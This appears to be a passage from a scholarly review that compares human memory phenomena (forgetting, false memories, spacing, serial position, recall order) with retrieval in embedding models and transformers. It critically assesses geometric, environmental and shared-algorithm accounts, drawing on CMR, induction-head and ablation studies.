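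Keyword search showed no forgetting. Barman and colleagues argue that it avoided forgetting by ignoring meaning, and they cite as evidence that its results matched those of embedding search on only 15.5 per cent of queries. That figure shows that the two methods rank texts differently, but it is a poor measure of usefulness because it counts every disagreement against keyword search, even when keyword search is right. Keyword search also met their minimal definition of a memory organised by meaning, since across 143 pairs of sentences it rated related sentences as more similar, on average, than unrelated ones. Meeting that definition is therefore not enough to cause forgetting.

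For the lure test, the experimenters gave Qwen2.5-7B each word list in its prompt and asked whether a given word was on it. The model rejected every lure. The two zeros in the table appear to come from this procedure, so they don't measure memory in the weights. Barman and colleagues say the model rejected the lures because it could check the exact words in its prompt, even though its internal representations of lures and studied words are close together. They call this a behavioural override. The prompt asked for a yes or no, and they scored the first such answer, so the experiment does not show whether the model reasoned about the list or matched the word to an earlier token.

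People can reason too, yet they accept many lures. Barman and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that human memory has no literal record like the text in a prompt, so people check where a memory came from using the same overlapping representations. The second is that checking takes effort, so people don't always do it. Both are plausible, but the experiments with artificial systems cannot test them. They also make the theory harder to refute, because a high error rate supports it and a rate of zero is treated as an override.

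The spacing effect reversed when Qwen2.5-7B had to retrieve facts from its context window. The model retrieved every fact after massed study and none after any spaced schedule. Barman and colleagues attribute this to the limited window, saying that the filler text between repetitions pushed the target out of the model's reach. If so, the test measured capacity and could not reveal whether spacing helps. It does show that systems that represent meaning do not all benefit from spacing.

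### Why the proof cannot predict human rates

Barman and colleagues state that their theorem "bounds the existence of these phenomena, not their magnitude". With a μ of one in a billion, a memory that received a million new items would still retain 99.9 per cent of its old ones, and it would satisfy the theorem as well as a memory that had lost almost everything.

The number of dimensions has a similar effect. The chance that a new memory falls within a small radius of a stored one is proportional to that radius raised to the power of the local dimensionality. Halving the radius makes competitors about a thousand times rarer in 10 dimensions, but about 10³⁰ times rarer in 100. The chance is above zero in both cases, but in 100 dimensions it might never matter.

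The experiments with BGE-large confirm that the size of the effect depends heavily on the settings. Barman and colleagues first obtained an exponent of 0.002 with all 1,024 dimensions and 40,000 near competitors. In the later paper, the same model had an exponent of 0.440 with only 10,000 competitors, but the noise setting had risen from 0.15 to 0.5, among other changes. That paper's table of possible remedies gives 0.831 for the unaltered model with 5,000 competitors.

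Barman and colleagues tested one of those remedies by adding zeros to lengthen each embedding, and they use the result to argue that more nominal dimensions do not help. Added zeros cannot change the cosine similarity between two embeddings, yet the exponent was 0.332 with 2,048 dimensions and 0.308 with 4,096, far below 0.831. Noise is a likely cause, because their formula spreads a fixed amount of it over all the dimensions. In the longest embeddings, three-quarters of the noise would fall on the added zeros, where it could not favour a competitor.

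Other remedies more clearly reduced accuracy. Making 500 embeddings perpendicular to one another removed interference but reduced the accuracy of finding the nearest neighbour in meaning to zero. Grouping the stored embeddings into 2,500 clusters gave an exponent of 0.163 and 92.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.432 and 98.8 per cent for 50 clusters. A memory can therefore forget much less and keep most of its usefulness, even if it cannot eliminate forgetting.

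### Effective dimensionality in models and in the cortex

The comparison with the brain depends on effective dimensionality, but the two papers give three different values for BGE-large. Two of them, 16.3 and 158, are participation ratios. This ratio is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each principal component. It is 10 if ten components share the variance equally, and close to 1 if one component has nearly all of it. The third value, 10.6, is calculated from the distances between each embedding and its nearest neighbours, and describes the number of directions in which embeddings vary locally.

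Barman and colleagues say that the low participation ratio came from embeddings they had already reduced with principal component analysis. This would explain why, in the first paper, all three models had ratios of about 16 and each needed only 19 components to account for 99 per cent of the variance. An analysis that kept only about 20 components of each model would be expected to give these results. In the later paper, BGE-large needed 642 components. The earlier claim that all three models use about 16 dimensions therefore has little support.

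The later paper instead relies on the local value of 10.6. A local measure is sensible in principle because competitors are close neighbours, but nearest-neighbour estimates become unreliable as dimensionality rises. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on synthetic data of known dimensionality in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*. The estimates were around 10 or lower whether the data had 10, 20 or 40 dimensions. The estimate of 10.6 could therefore be correct, or the true dimensionality could be much higher.

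The range of 100 to 500 for the brain comes partly from *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, by Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019). They recorded large populations of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice viewing natural images. The variance of the nth principal component was proportional to 1/n, so the tenth component had a tenth of the variance of the first. They also proved that if the variance fell more slowly, small changes in an image could dominate the neural response. The cortex seemed to use nearly as many dimensions as it could while still responding similarly to similar images.

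Fadanni and colleagues reanalysed two of these recordings, in which one mouse viewed 2,800 images and the experimenters recorded about 10,000 neurons. They used several measures, including a new local method designed to remain accurate in high dimensions. Their results allow a comparison in which the measure is at least similar for model and brain:

| Measure | BGE-large, first paper | BGE-large, later paper | Mouse visual cortex |
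|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 16.3 | 158 | about 140 |
| Components for 95% of variance | 17.6 | 404 | about 1,200 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate | not given | 10.6 | about 55 and 30 |
| New local method | not given | not given | 215 and 189 |

BGE-large and the mouse cortex have nearly the same dimensionality by participation ratio, but the cortex has about three to five times as many dimensions by the other two measures available for both. Comparing the model's local value of 10.6 with the cortex's range of 100 to 500 exaggerates the difference because it mixes measures. The cortical values also depend on the stimuli. When the mouse saw only 32 images, the new local method gave about 20 dimensions.

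Later work has lowered the estimate of dimensionality in visual cortex. Pospisil and Pillow (2025), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, corrected for noise and found that the variance of the later components falls faster than 1/n. *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information* gives the exponent as about 0.5 for the first ten components and 1.2 for the rest. At 1.2, the thousandth component has about 1/250 of the variance of the tenth, compared with 1/100 under the 1/n rule. Pospisil and Pillow call the resulting representation "substantially lower-dimensional", and this lower dimensionality makes interference in the cortex more plausible than the older estimate did.

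But visual cortex may be a poor guide to memory. Barman and colleagues note that the hippocampus, a structure essential for remembering events, may use fewer dimensions. They consider their conclusion safe because they expect interference at any effective dimensionality below about 100, yet the cortical range they cite begins at 100. High dimensionality may be common in other cortical areas. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, by Fusi and Paninski, reports it across more than 40 regions in mice making decisions. None of these recordings measures how close together the brain stores memories of related words.

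### Whether human memory meets the axioms

The scoring rule is plausible for a single step of retrieval, because a neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold computes something close to the required score. But remembering may involve several steps, with each result changing the next query or triggering a check. The theorem does not cover a memory that combines an approximate search with a separate, exact check, and Barman and colleagues have not shown that human memory lacks such a check.

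Human memory does not meet the condition that only meaning is relevant. In a recognition test, people cannot tell from the meanings of "bed" and "sleep" which of them was on the list. People also use time when they recall, as the contiguity effect shows. The proofs about forgetting and lures do not depend on this condition, so this does not refute them. But if the brain stores information about time and place along with meaning, two memories with similar meanings can be far apart, and μ will be smaller than an estimate based on an embedding of their meanings.

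The assumption that no memory is isolated faces a similar difficulty. Barman and colleagues themselves describe the hippocampus as keeping "pattern-separated representations", in which similar experiences produce dissimilar patterns of activity. The cortex extracts what experiences have in common. Pattern separation would reduce the number of competitors in the hippocampus but not necessarily remove them all, so interference could still cause some forgetting. Predicting how much would require knowing μ for human memories, which neither paper estimates.

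## The view that brains and models fit the same environment

In Barman and colleagues' formula for the forgetting exponent, one term, α, describes the environment rather than the memory. Other researchers give the environment a much larger role. They argue that human memories fade roughly as fast as information loses its usefulness, and that a model trained to predict human text could learn to treat old information the same way. If so, people and models could behave alike even if they represent meaning quite differently.

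### Memory as a forecast of what a person will need

The psychologist John Anderson called his approach rational analysis. In 1989, he and Robert Milson used it to ask what an ideal memory would do and to check whether human memory does it. Schooler and Anderson (1991) explain in *Does Memory Reflect Statistical Regularity in the Environment?* that the 1989 work derived optimal performance from assumptions about the goals of memory, the resources needed to achieve them and the statistics of the environment.

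The argument starts from the premise that a person has far too many memories to consider them all whenever a question comes up. Let p be the probability that the person needs a particular memory now, G the gain from retrieving it and C the effort of considering it. The best policy is to consider memories from the highest p to the lowest and stop when pG falls below C. For example, if a successful retrieval is worth 100 times the effort of considering one memory, any memory with a p below 1 per cent isn't worth considering. The person therefore fails to retrieve it, which an observer would call forgetting.

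Anderson and Milson took their statistics from a mathematical model of library borrowing, so their case rested on an analogy between memories and books. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, instead measured demands that people's surroundings place on their memories. They used two years of *New York Times* headlines, a collection of speech to children, and the e-mail Anderson received between 1985 and 1989. A reader or child must retrieve the meaning of a word in a headline or utterance, and the recipient of a message must remember something about its sender.

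They used each stretch of 100 days, or 100 utterances, to predict which words would occur in the next day or utterance. "Reagan", for instance, occurred 52 times in one 100-day period. They pooled all the words that had occurred 52 times in such a period to estimate how likely a word with that frequency was to appear on day 101.

| Source | Chance of recurring, divided by past frequency | Recency exponent | Exponent for items seen twice, close together | Exponent for items seen twice, further apart |
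|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Speech to children | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| E-mail | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.48 |

How often a word had appeared in the past predicted how likely it was to appear again. A word that had appeared in headlines on 20 of the past 100 days had a 20 per cent chance of appearing in them the next day. The equivalent figures were about 15 per cent for speech and 18 per cent for e-mail.

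Anderson and Schooler found that the odds that a person would need an item fell as a power function of the time since the item last occurred. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person will need the item. In the headlines, the odds for a word last seen 100 days earlier were about 1/29 of the odds for a word seen the day before. An exponential function, in which the odds would fall by the same proportion every day, did not fit any of the three sources.

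The sources also contained a counterpart of the spacing effect. Anderson and Schooler selected items that had occurred twice in the window. An item was more likely to recur if its two occurrences had been close together, when the second was recent, or far apart, when the second was long ago. Two headlines about an accident in the same week suggest a brief news story that will probably be over two months later, whereas two headlines a month apart suggest a lasting topic. People's memory for word pairs shows the same reversal. Anderson and Schooler's comparison holds the time since the second occurrence constant, whereas Barman and colleagues' spacing simulation produced a benefit only because the spaced copies were newer.

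### What the match in the curves shows

Anderson and Schooler claim only that the curves for memory and the environment have the same form, not that they are equally steep. They fitted an exponent of 0.126 to Ebbinghaus's savings, far below the 0.73 to 0.83 in the environment. Their theory predicts that if the odds of needing a memory follow a power function, retrieval time and the odds of recall will too, but it allows the exponents to differ.

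Part of the gap comes from how the environmental exponents were calculated. Words seen yesterday are mostly common words, which are likely to recur anyway, so the overall curve mixes the effects of recency and frequency. Memory experiments usually control how many times a person studies each item, so the exponents for items seen exactly twice are the fairer comparison. Most of these are lower, but they still range from 0.20 to 1.03, so the theory, like the geometric theory, can accommodate many human exponents.

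Anderson and Schooler believe that memory has its structure because the environment has the same structure, but they acknowledge that someone could regard the match as an accident. Memory could also have shaped the sources, since people produced all three and tend to write and talk about what they remember. A recency curve in headlines, for example, might partly reflect journalists' memories. Records of events that do not depend on human memory, such as the weather or encounters with animals, would be better evidence for the causal claim.

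Even if the claim is right, it doesn't identify a mechanism. Anderson and Schooler write that whatever memory is doing "parallels a correct statistical inference", but they don't commit to an account of how retrieval works. In Marr's terms, they explain what memory computes and why, so the same explanation could apply to two systems that use different algorithms.

### The formula for activation

Anderson's ACT-R model turns this analysis into a formula. An item's activation has two parts. One depends on the current cues and produces the fan effect. The other, called base-level activation, depends on how often and how recently the person has used the item:

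B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the times since each use, and d is a decay rate that modellers usually set to 0.5. The sum inside the logarithm is meant to be proportional to the odds that the person will need the item.

One practice 4 days ago contributes 4^−0.5, or 0.5, which gives a B of −0.69. One practice 100 days ago contributes 0.1, which gives a B of −2.30. The item practised 4 days ago therefore has five times the odds of the other. If a person practised the same item both times, the contributions add up to 0.6 and B is −0.51, so the older practice still raises the odds by a fifth.

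With a fixed d, the formula cannot explain the spacing effect. If the last practice was 14 days ago, an earlier practice 15 days ago always contributes more than one 28 days ago, so massed study should produce better memory. Anderson and Schooler's own version avoids this by giving each practice its own decay rate, which is lower when more time has passed since the previous practice. The second of two massed practices then fades quickly. They chose this rule to fit the spacing data and thought an explanation of the underlying process would have to come from the physical changes in the brain during learning.

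### Why predicting text could teach the same statistics

Cao and colleagues, who include Schooler, base their comparison of human memory with next-token prediction on rational analysis. The training procedure makes this comparison plausible. For each token in the training text, the model receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. Suppose a name last mentioned 100 words ago is the next word once in 200 cases, and a name last mentioned 1,000 words ago once in 1,000 cases. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 per cent will have a lower average penalty than one that ignores recency. If recurrence in text follows a power function, training should push the model's predictions towards the same function. Of Anderson and Schooler's three sources, the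 closest to next-token prediction is speech to children, where recency is measured in utterances instead of days.

However, a model can give an old name a low probability of coming next without having forgotten it, and may retrieve it perfectly when asked for it. In rational analysis, people forget because the effort of searching for unlikely memories outweighs the benefit. A standard transformer compares its query with every earlier token in the window anyway, so ignoring old tokens saves no computation. The statistics of the text can produce forgetting only if the model has some other limit, such as competition for attention.

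The link is even weaker for facts in the model's weights. Developers usually shuffle the training documents, which removes most information about how many days separated two uses of a fact. Shuffling doesn't change how often each fact appears, so a model could still learn that common facts are more useful than rare ones, but it could not learn a forgetting curve over days in the same way.

### Serial position and the demands of training

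Language models often answer less accurately when the relevant information is in the middle of a long prompt. This "lost in the middle" effect resembles the human serial position curve, in which people recall the first items in a list (primacy) and the last items (recency) better than those in between. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, found such a curve when pre-trained models recalled lists of facts. In the Pythia family, models of every size showed primacy, but only some showed recency.

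Pre-trained models have seen too much text for anyone to know which part of it caused the curve. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (*Lost in the Middle*, 2025) therefore trained models from scratch on tasks whose demands they controlled. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, each on 100,000 lists of 64 random nouns.

In the free recall task, the model had to produce the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In the running span task, it had to produce only the last one to seven words. Every training trial required the last word, but only about one in seven required the seventh word from the end. A third group of models did both tasks on each list.

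After training on free recall, the models recalled nearly every word. They usually began with the first word and continued in order, so primacy showed mainly in where they started. After training on running span, they recalled the last words best. The GPT-2 models trained on both tasks produced a U-shaped curve, with the lowest accuracy in the middle. Llama still recalled almost everything, but now it sometimes began at the start of the list and sometimes near the end.

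Salvatore and colleagues interpret the U-shape as an adaptation to mixed demands, not simply as a loss of information. The evidence is good for recency, but the result is unsurprising because the training rewarded that pattern. In a second experiment, which was closer to ordinary language training, the models saw a list of symbols, then a short run from it, and had to fill in the symbols that followed. Mixing questions about all positions with extra questions about the end again produced a U-shape, though it was much shallower in Llama.

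Primacy is harder to attribute to the environment, because the free recall task favoured no position. The researchers trained two other kinds of network on the task, and only one showed primacy. The recurrent network, which reads a list one word at a time, had strong primacy. T5, whose encoder can use the words on both sides of each word, had a flat recall curve and was about equally likely to start recall at any position.

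Salvatore and colleagues also tested the role of attention sinks, a feature of transformers in which the first token attracts most of the attention even though it carries little meaning. When they disrupted the attention layers with the clearest sinks, free recall got worse, especially for the first word, and the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks lost their U-shape. Running span did not change significantly. Disrupting whole layers also affects anything else those layers do, but the difference between the tasks suggests that the sinks contribute to primacy. No one has shown that human primacy has a similar cause.

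The results for Llama fit a version of rational analysis in which limited resources force a trade-off. A small model that can't recall everything performs better if it favours the positions needed most often in training, but the trade-off is weaker for a larger model. On this account, a shared environment should produce similar errors only in systems with similar limits.

### Why a hard task might force a shared mechanism

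So far the argument supports a shared constraint. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Rosa Cao (who did not work on the language-model study by Cao and colleagues) and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins give a reason to infer a shared mechanism from a shared task. Their contravariance principle states that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, and the more similar those systems are likely to be.

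They count task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. Telling a circle from a square on a grey background is easy, and very different networks can learn to do it. Sorting real-world photographs into 1,000 categories rules out most of those networks. If a brain and an artificial network both succeed at the harder task, they are less likely to do so in unrelated ways.

Cao and Yamins draw their main evidence from vision. Networks trained to classify photographs, without any brain data, predicted the activity of neurons in several areas of the primate visual cortex, and later layers matched later areas. Untrained networks, shallower networks and models that were simply given the correct category predicted the activity less well. Cao and Yamins argue that such a detailed match would be an extraordinary coincidence if the networks and the brain shared no important functional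 features.

They admit that the principle is close to a tautology, and that it fails where evolution produced one of many possible solutions by chance. They also accept that brains face constraints on energy, materials and development that artificial networks do not. Whether a particular task is hard enough is an empirical question.

By this standard, many memory experiments are poor evidence for a shared mechanism. A text file can store and return a list of 64 nouns perfectly, so recalling the list rules out very few designs. Predicting ordinary language is much harder, so doing it well rules out many more. The principle therefore better supports claims that people and models process language similarly than claims that they recall word lists similarly.

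In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of the principle for artificial networks. They measure a task's difficulty by the minimum number of units in a layer that must respond nonlinearly for the network to perform the task. They then compare two networks that match linearly in two neighbouring layers, meaning that a linear formula converts one network's activity into the other's. If the task requires nonlinear responses from 600 of the 1,000 units in the earlier layer, at least 600 of that layer's units must have individual counterparts in the other network. They also prove that if two networks have no redundant units and their final layers match linearly, their earlier layers must match too, except in very rare cases.

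Yamins and Nayebi conclude from this that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks. The proof assumes that neither system has redundant units and that learning does not lead to the rare exceptions. They leave both assumptions to future work, and brains may well have redundant units. The second theorem also assumes that the final layers already match, which is a stronger condition than two systems giving the same answers.

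The result is also difficult to apply to memory because the theorems concern two solutions to the same task, and people do not use their memories only to predict text. Yamins and Nayebi distinguish their principle from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different tasks develop similar representations because the tasks reflect the same world. They expect much less similarity when the tasks differ, and that case seems closer to the comparison between human memory and language models.

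### The dispute over grid cells

Research on navigation shows that systems can perform the same task without sharing a solution. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus. As an animal explores a space, each grid cell fires at many locations that together form a regular triangular lattice. Several groups had reported that artificial networks develop similar units when they learn path integration, which is tracking position by adding up one's own movements.

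Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks on this task in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though the researchers concentrated their search on settings that earlier papers had found favourable and counted a network as a possible success if a single unit had a sufficiently grid-like pattern.

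Whether grid cells appeared depended on how the network had to represent position in its output. None appeared when it gave ordinary coordinates, or when each output unit responded to one region with a simple bell-shaped profile. They appeared when the output units had a particular profile with an excited centre and an inhibited surround, and the width of that profile determined the spacing of the grid. Real grid cells come in several groups with different spacings, but almost every network that formed a grid produced only one spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that modellers had, in effect, built the expected result into the output.

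Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, defend the original finding. They report that networks trained on path integration develop hexagonal grids if their units cannot have negative firing rates, and use the mathematics of pattern formation to explain why. Their trained networks also fitted neural recordings better than models designed by hand. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, argue that grids almost never appear unless researchers insert them by other means. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the conditions that produce grids are natural. Schaeffer and colleagues object that place cells, the hippocampal neurons that the output units are supposed to represent, have no inhibited surround.

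A later review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), offers a partial reconciliation. It argues that grid cells are the most efficient code for space that also supports path integration, and that a different code would be more efficient if path integration were not needed. Researchers have expressed the requirements for accuracy, path integration and biological plausibility in various ways and still obtained grids. If this is right, the full set of requirements constrains the solution, and the task is only part of that set.

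Cao and Yamins could reply that path integration in an empty square is too easy a task to force solutions to converge. This defence is reasonable only if they can measure a task's difficulty independently of whether its solutions converge. Otherwise, they could call a task easy whenever its solutions differ, and no result could count against the principle. Yamins and Nayebi propose a measure that could solve this problem, but they have not calculated it for real tasks.

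### How the environmental and geometric views differ

In the geometric view, crowding would cause errors even if every memory remained equally useful. The environmental view instead attributes errors to the rate at which information about the outside world stops being useful. A system could match that rate with crowded embeddings, sparse embeddings or no embeddings.

Barman and colleagues' main forgetting experiment combined the two causes. At long delays, its time weight is proportional to the contribution of a single practice in ACT-R with the usual decay parameter, d = 0.5. A supporter of rational analysis could say that the experimenters added the environmental part by hand and that the competitors then turned it into forgetting.

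The views also disagree about how forgetting should change if topics go out of use more quickly. Rational analysis predicts steeper forgetting, because old information is less likely to be useful. Barman and colleagues' formula, b = β(1 − α), predicts shallower forgetting at long delays, because a larger α means that similar, competing items also stop arriving sooner. The α of 0.513 that they attribute to Anderson and Schooler also differs from the recency exponent of 0.73 for headlines. If 0.73 is the right value, the predicted b falls from 0.49 to 0.27 when β is 1. Experiments that alter how topics recur in a model's training text could test these predictions.

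False memories are easier to explain on the geometric view than on this one. Anderson and Schooler measured when words recur after people have encountered them. Their recency curves don't explain why someone would remember reading "sleep" when it wasn't on the study list. Proponents of rational analysis could add that related words tend to occur together, so "bed" and "tired" make "sleep" more likely to be useful. That would explain why the word comes to mind, but not why people mistake it for one they studied.

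## The view that transformers and the brain share an algorithm

A third group of researchers proposes that people and transformers both use a present cue to find an earlier moment, then retrieve what came with it. This account specifies the steps of retrieval, whereas the previous two describe only what may limit memory, namely a crowded space of meanings and a changing environment. The researchers rely mainly on the order in which people recall words and on models of the hippocampus.

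### Attention as an associative memory

Besides the key that a transformer compares with its query, each earlier token has a value, which holds the information that the query gets back. The score for a match is the sum of the products of the query's and the key's numbers, divided by the square root of d, the number of values in the key. A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their total, so that the weights add up to 1. The output is a weighted average of the values:

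output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

If three tokens score 4, 1 and 1, the first receives 91 per cent of the weight and the output is close to that token's value. If they score 4, 4 and 1, the first two receive 49 per cent each and the output blends their values.

This operation resembles the Hopfield network, a model of memory that John Hopfield described in 1982. The network stores patterns in the connections between simple units. When it receives a damaged pattern, it updates the units repeatedly until they settle, ideally on the most similar stored pattern. A network of 1,000 units can store only about 138 random patterns, even if one tolerates small errors.

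Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, devised a version of the Hopfield network whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Each update replaces the current state with an average of the stored patterns, weighted by softmax. If the state is the query and the stored patterns are the keys, this is the attention formula. They proved that one update is usually enough to retrieve a pattern that differs clearly from the others, which matters because a transformer layer applies attention only once. When several stored patterns are similar, the network settles on a blend of them.

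The match is exact only under certain conditions. A Hopfield network returns the stored pattern itself, whereas a transformer returns a separate value. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) states the equivalence for the case where the matrices that produce queries, keys and values leave their input unchanged, but a trained transformer's output depends heavily on how those matrices change the input. Ramsauer and colleagues also found that attention in trained models mostly averages over all the input positions in early layers and over subsets of them in later layers, so much of what attention does is unlike recalling a single memory.

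The equivalence is between two artificial systems, so by itself it isn't evidence about the brain. It also covers a very broad class of systems. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) explain in *Key-value memory in the brain* that changing how the formula measures similarity, or how sharply it favours the best match, produces several classic memory models. Even an ordinary linear layer trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors, gives the same outputs as a key-value memory of its past errors. When so many systems fit the description, the fit of both brains and transformers is weak evidence that they are alike in more specific ways. Recall order is a more demanding test.

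### How a drifting context explains recall order

The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR), which Sean Polyn, Kenneth Norman and Michael Kahana published in 2009, explains the contiguity effect and its forward bias with a mental context that changes gradually as the list goes by. The model represents this context as a list of numbers and updates it with each word:

new context = ρ × old context + β × input from the current word

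The larger β is, the faster the context changes. The model sets ρ so that the length of the context stays at 1. If β is 0.6, ρ is 0.8, and the first word enters the context with a strength of 0.6, which falls to 0.48 after the second word and 0.38 after the third. The context is therefore a record of recent words in which older words are weaker. CMR links each word, in both directions, to the context just before the word appeared.

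Suppose a person has studied five unrelated words and has just recalled the third. In CMR, this brings back both the input that the word added to the context during study and the context from just before the word appeared. The input was present only in contexts after the third word, so it favours the fourth and fifth. The earlier context resembles the contexts on both sides equally, so it favours near neighbours in either direction. The table shows how strongly each cue activates the remaining words when β is 0.6, ignoring any context left over from before the recall.

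| Word | Word's own input | Context from study | 20% own input, 80% study context |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Fourth | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Fifth | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

With the mixture in the last column, the next word is the most likely, followed by the previous word, the word two ahead and the word two back. Human recall tends to follow the same order. The contiguity effect comes from the gradual change in context, and the forward bias comes from the word's own input.

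CMR's recall pattern depends on its settings. For example, if β is 1 and the word's own input is the only cue, the context contains only the latest word, and the model recalls the list in its original order. This flexibility helps CMR describe people who recall in different ways, but it also lets the model fit behaviour that is not typical of human free recall.

### From CMR to an induction head

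Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Some heads are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. If a prompt contains "light cat table water" and later "cat", an induction head attends to "table" and makes it more likely to be the next word.

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, argue that one kind of induction head works much as CMR does. In this kind, an earlier head supplies part of the induction head's query, an arrangement called Q-composition. They match the two processes step by step:

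| Step | Transformer | CMR |
|---|---|---|
| Find the earlier "cat" | An early head matches the current "cat" with the earlier one | The recalled "cat" activates its link to a stored context |
| Retrieve its place in the list | The head copies the position of the earlier "cat" | The link brings back the context from just before "cat" |
| Move forwards | Learned weights convert this position into the next one | The input from "cat" makes the context resemble the one just after it |
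| Retrieve the next word | The induction head finds that position and copies "table" | The context activates "table", the word linked to the most similar context |

The correspondence is partly algebraic. CMR stores its links as sums of products of words and contexts. As in attention without softmax, retrieving from such a sum with a cue produces a weighted average in which each weight is the similarity between the cue and a stored item.

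Transformers also differ from CMR. Softmax exaggerates the best match, which CMR's links do not do. A transformer can assign positions to all its tokens at once, whereas CMR has to build each context from the one before it. Whether the two have "the same algorithm" depends on how closely their details must match to count as the same.

Induction heads can also work in a way that does not resemble CMR. In K-composition, an early head labels each token with the token before it, so "table" carries the label "cat". When "cat" appears again, the induction head attends to the token with that label, "table". It does this without first retrieving the position of the earlier "cat", so nothing in the process corresponds to the return of an earlier context in CMR. Both processes lead to the same prediction, and a head's attention to "table" does not show which one produced it. Researchers worked out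 the two processes in two-layer transformers, and Ji-An and colleagues expect heads in larger models to be more complicated.

### The early evidence from language models

Ji-An and colleagues looked for CMR-like heads in twelve language models: GPT-2, eight sizes of Pythia and three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They gave each model a list of 100 common words in random order, then the same list again. For each head, they measured how strongly a word in the second copy matched the words within five places of its first occurrence. They then adjusted four settings in CMR to fit each head's curve.

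The curves for induction heads in GPT-2 peaked near the repeated word and had a forward bias. Across the twelve models, CMR fitted the 20 strongest induction heads with an average error of 0.11, compared with 1.0 for a bell-shaped curve that also had four adjustable settings. The CMR-like heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. In Pythia, the fitted values of β rose early in training, as the models became better at predicting the repeated words, and reached a range similar to people's.

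The researchers also tested whether these heads affected performance on ordinary text. They ablated (switched off) either the 10 per cent of heads that best fitted CMR or an equal number of random heads, then measured how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In most of the models, ablating CMR-like heads reduced this advantage more than ablating random heads did, so the CMR-like heads seem to help models use earlier text. Ji-An and colleagues caution that other heads can compensate for missing ones, and that some other property of the CMR-like heads might explain the result.

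A good fit to CMR is also weaker evidence of human-like recall than it seems. CMR closely fitted a head that attended mainly to the earlier copy of the current word, not to the words next to that copy. The curves also showed scores inside individual heads before softmax, not the words the whole model would produce. Softmax turns a difference of 5 between two scores into a ratio of about 150 between their weights, so a curve that slopes gently before softmax can become a single spike after it. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that attention scores and human recall differ in scale.

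### A spike at the next word

In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) measured the predictions of whole models with seven to nine billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. From each family they used a base model, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests. Each prompt listed 500 common words in random order, then repeated one from the middle of the list. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to every word in the list as the next word, and averaged the results over 5,000 random orders to remove the effects of meaning.

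In five of the eight models, probability peaked prominently at the word that had followed the repeated one. The other neighbours had probabilities close to those of distant words, so the curve was a spike instead of the gradual, two-sided slope found in people. The base version of Mistral favoured the repeated word itself, and both versions of Llama had nearly flat curves. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the spike is more a feature of transformers than a reproduction of human memory.

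They then switched off the 100 heads with the highest induction scores, which measure how strongly a head attends to the word after an earlier occurrence of the current word. For comparison, they switched off 100 random heads from outside the top 300. The table gives the probability the models assigned to the word that had followed the repeated word the first time. For the tuned models, the baseline has one random head switched off.

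| Model | Baseline | 100 induction heads off | 100 random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral, base | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Qwen, base | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma, base | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |
| Llama, tuned | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |
| Mistral, tuned | 4.37% | 1.42% | 6.87% |
| Qwen, tuned | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Gemma, tuned | 0.50% | 0.16% | 1.44% |

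In most models, removing induction heads made the next word less likely, while removing random heads made it more likely. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the other heads normally work against the induction heads. The base version of Gemma, which had by far the largest spike, is an important exception. Removing random heads shrank its spike almost as much as removing induction heads did.

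Most of the probabilities are also very low. Spreading predictions evenly over the 500 words would give each one 0.2 per cent, and the base version of Qwen gave less than that even to the word at its peak. The models mostly put their probability on something other than a word from the list. That is reasonable, since the prompt contained no instruction to recall one, but it makes the test a poor equivalent of free recall, in which people know they have to produce words from the list.

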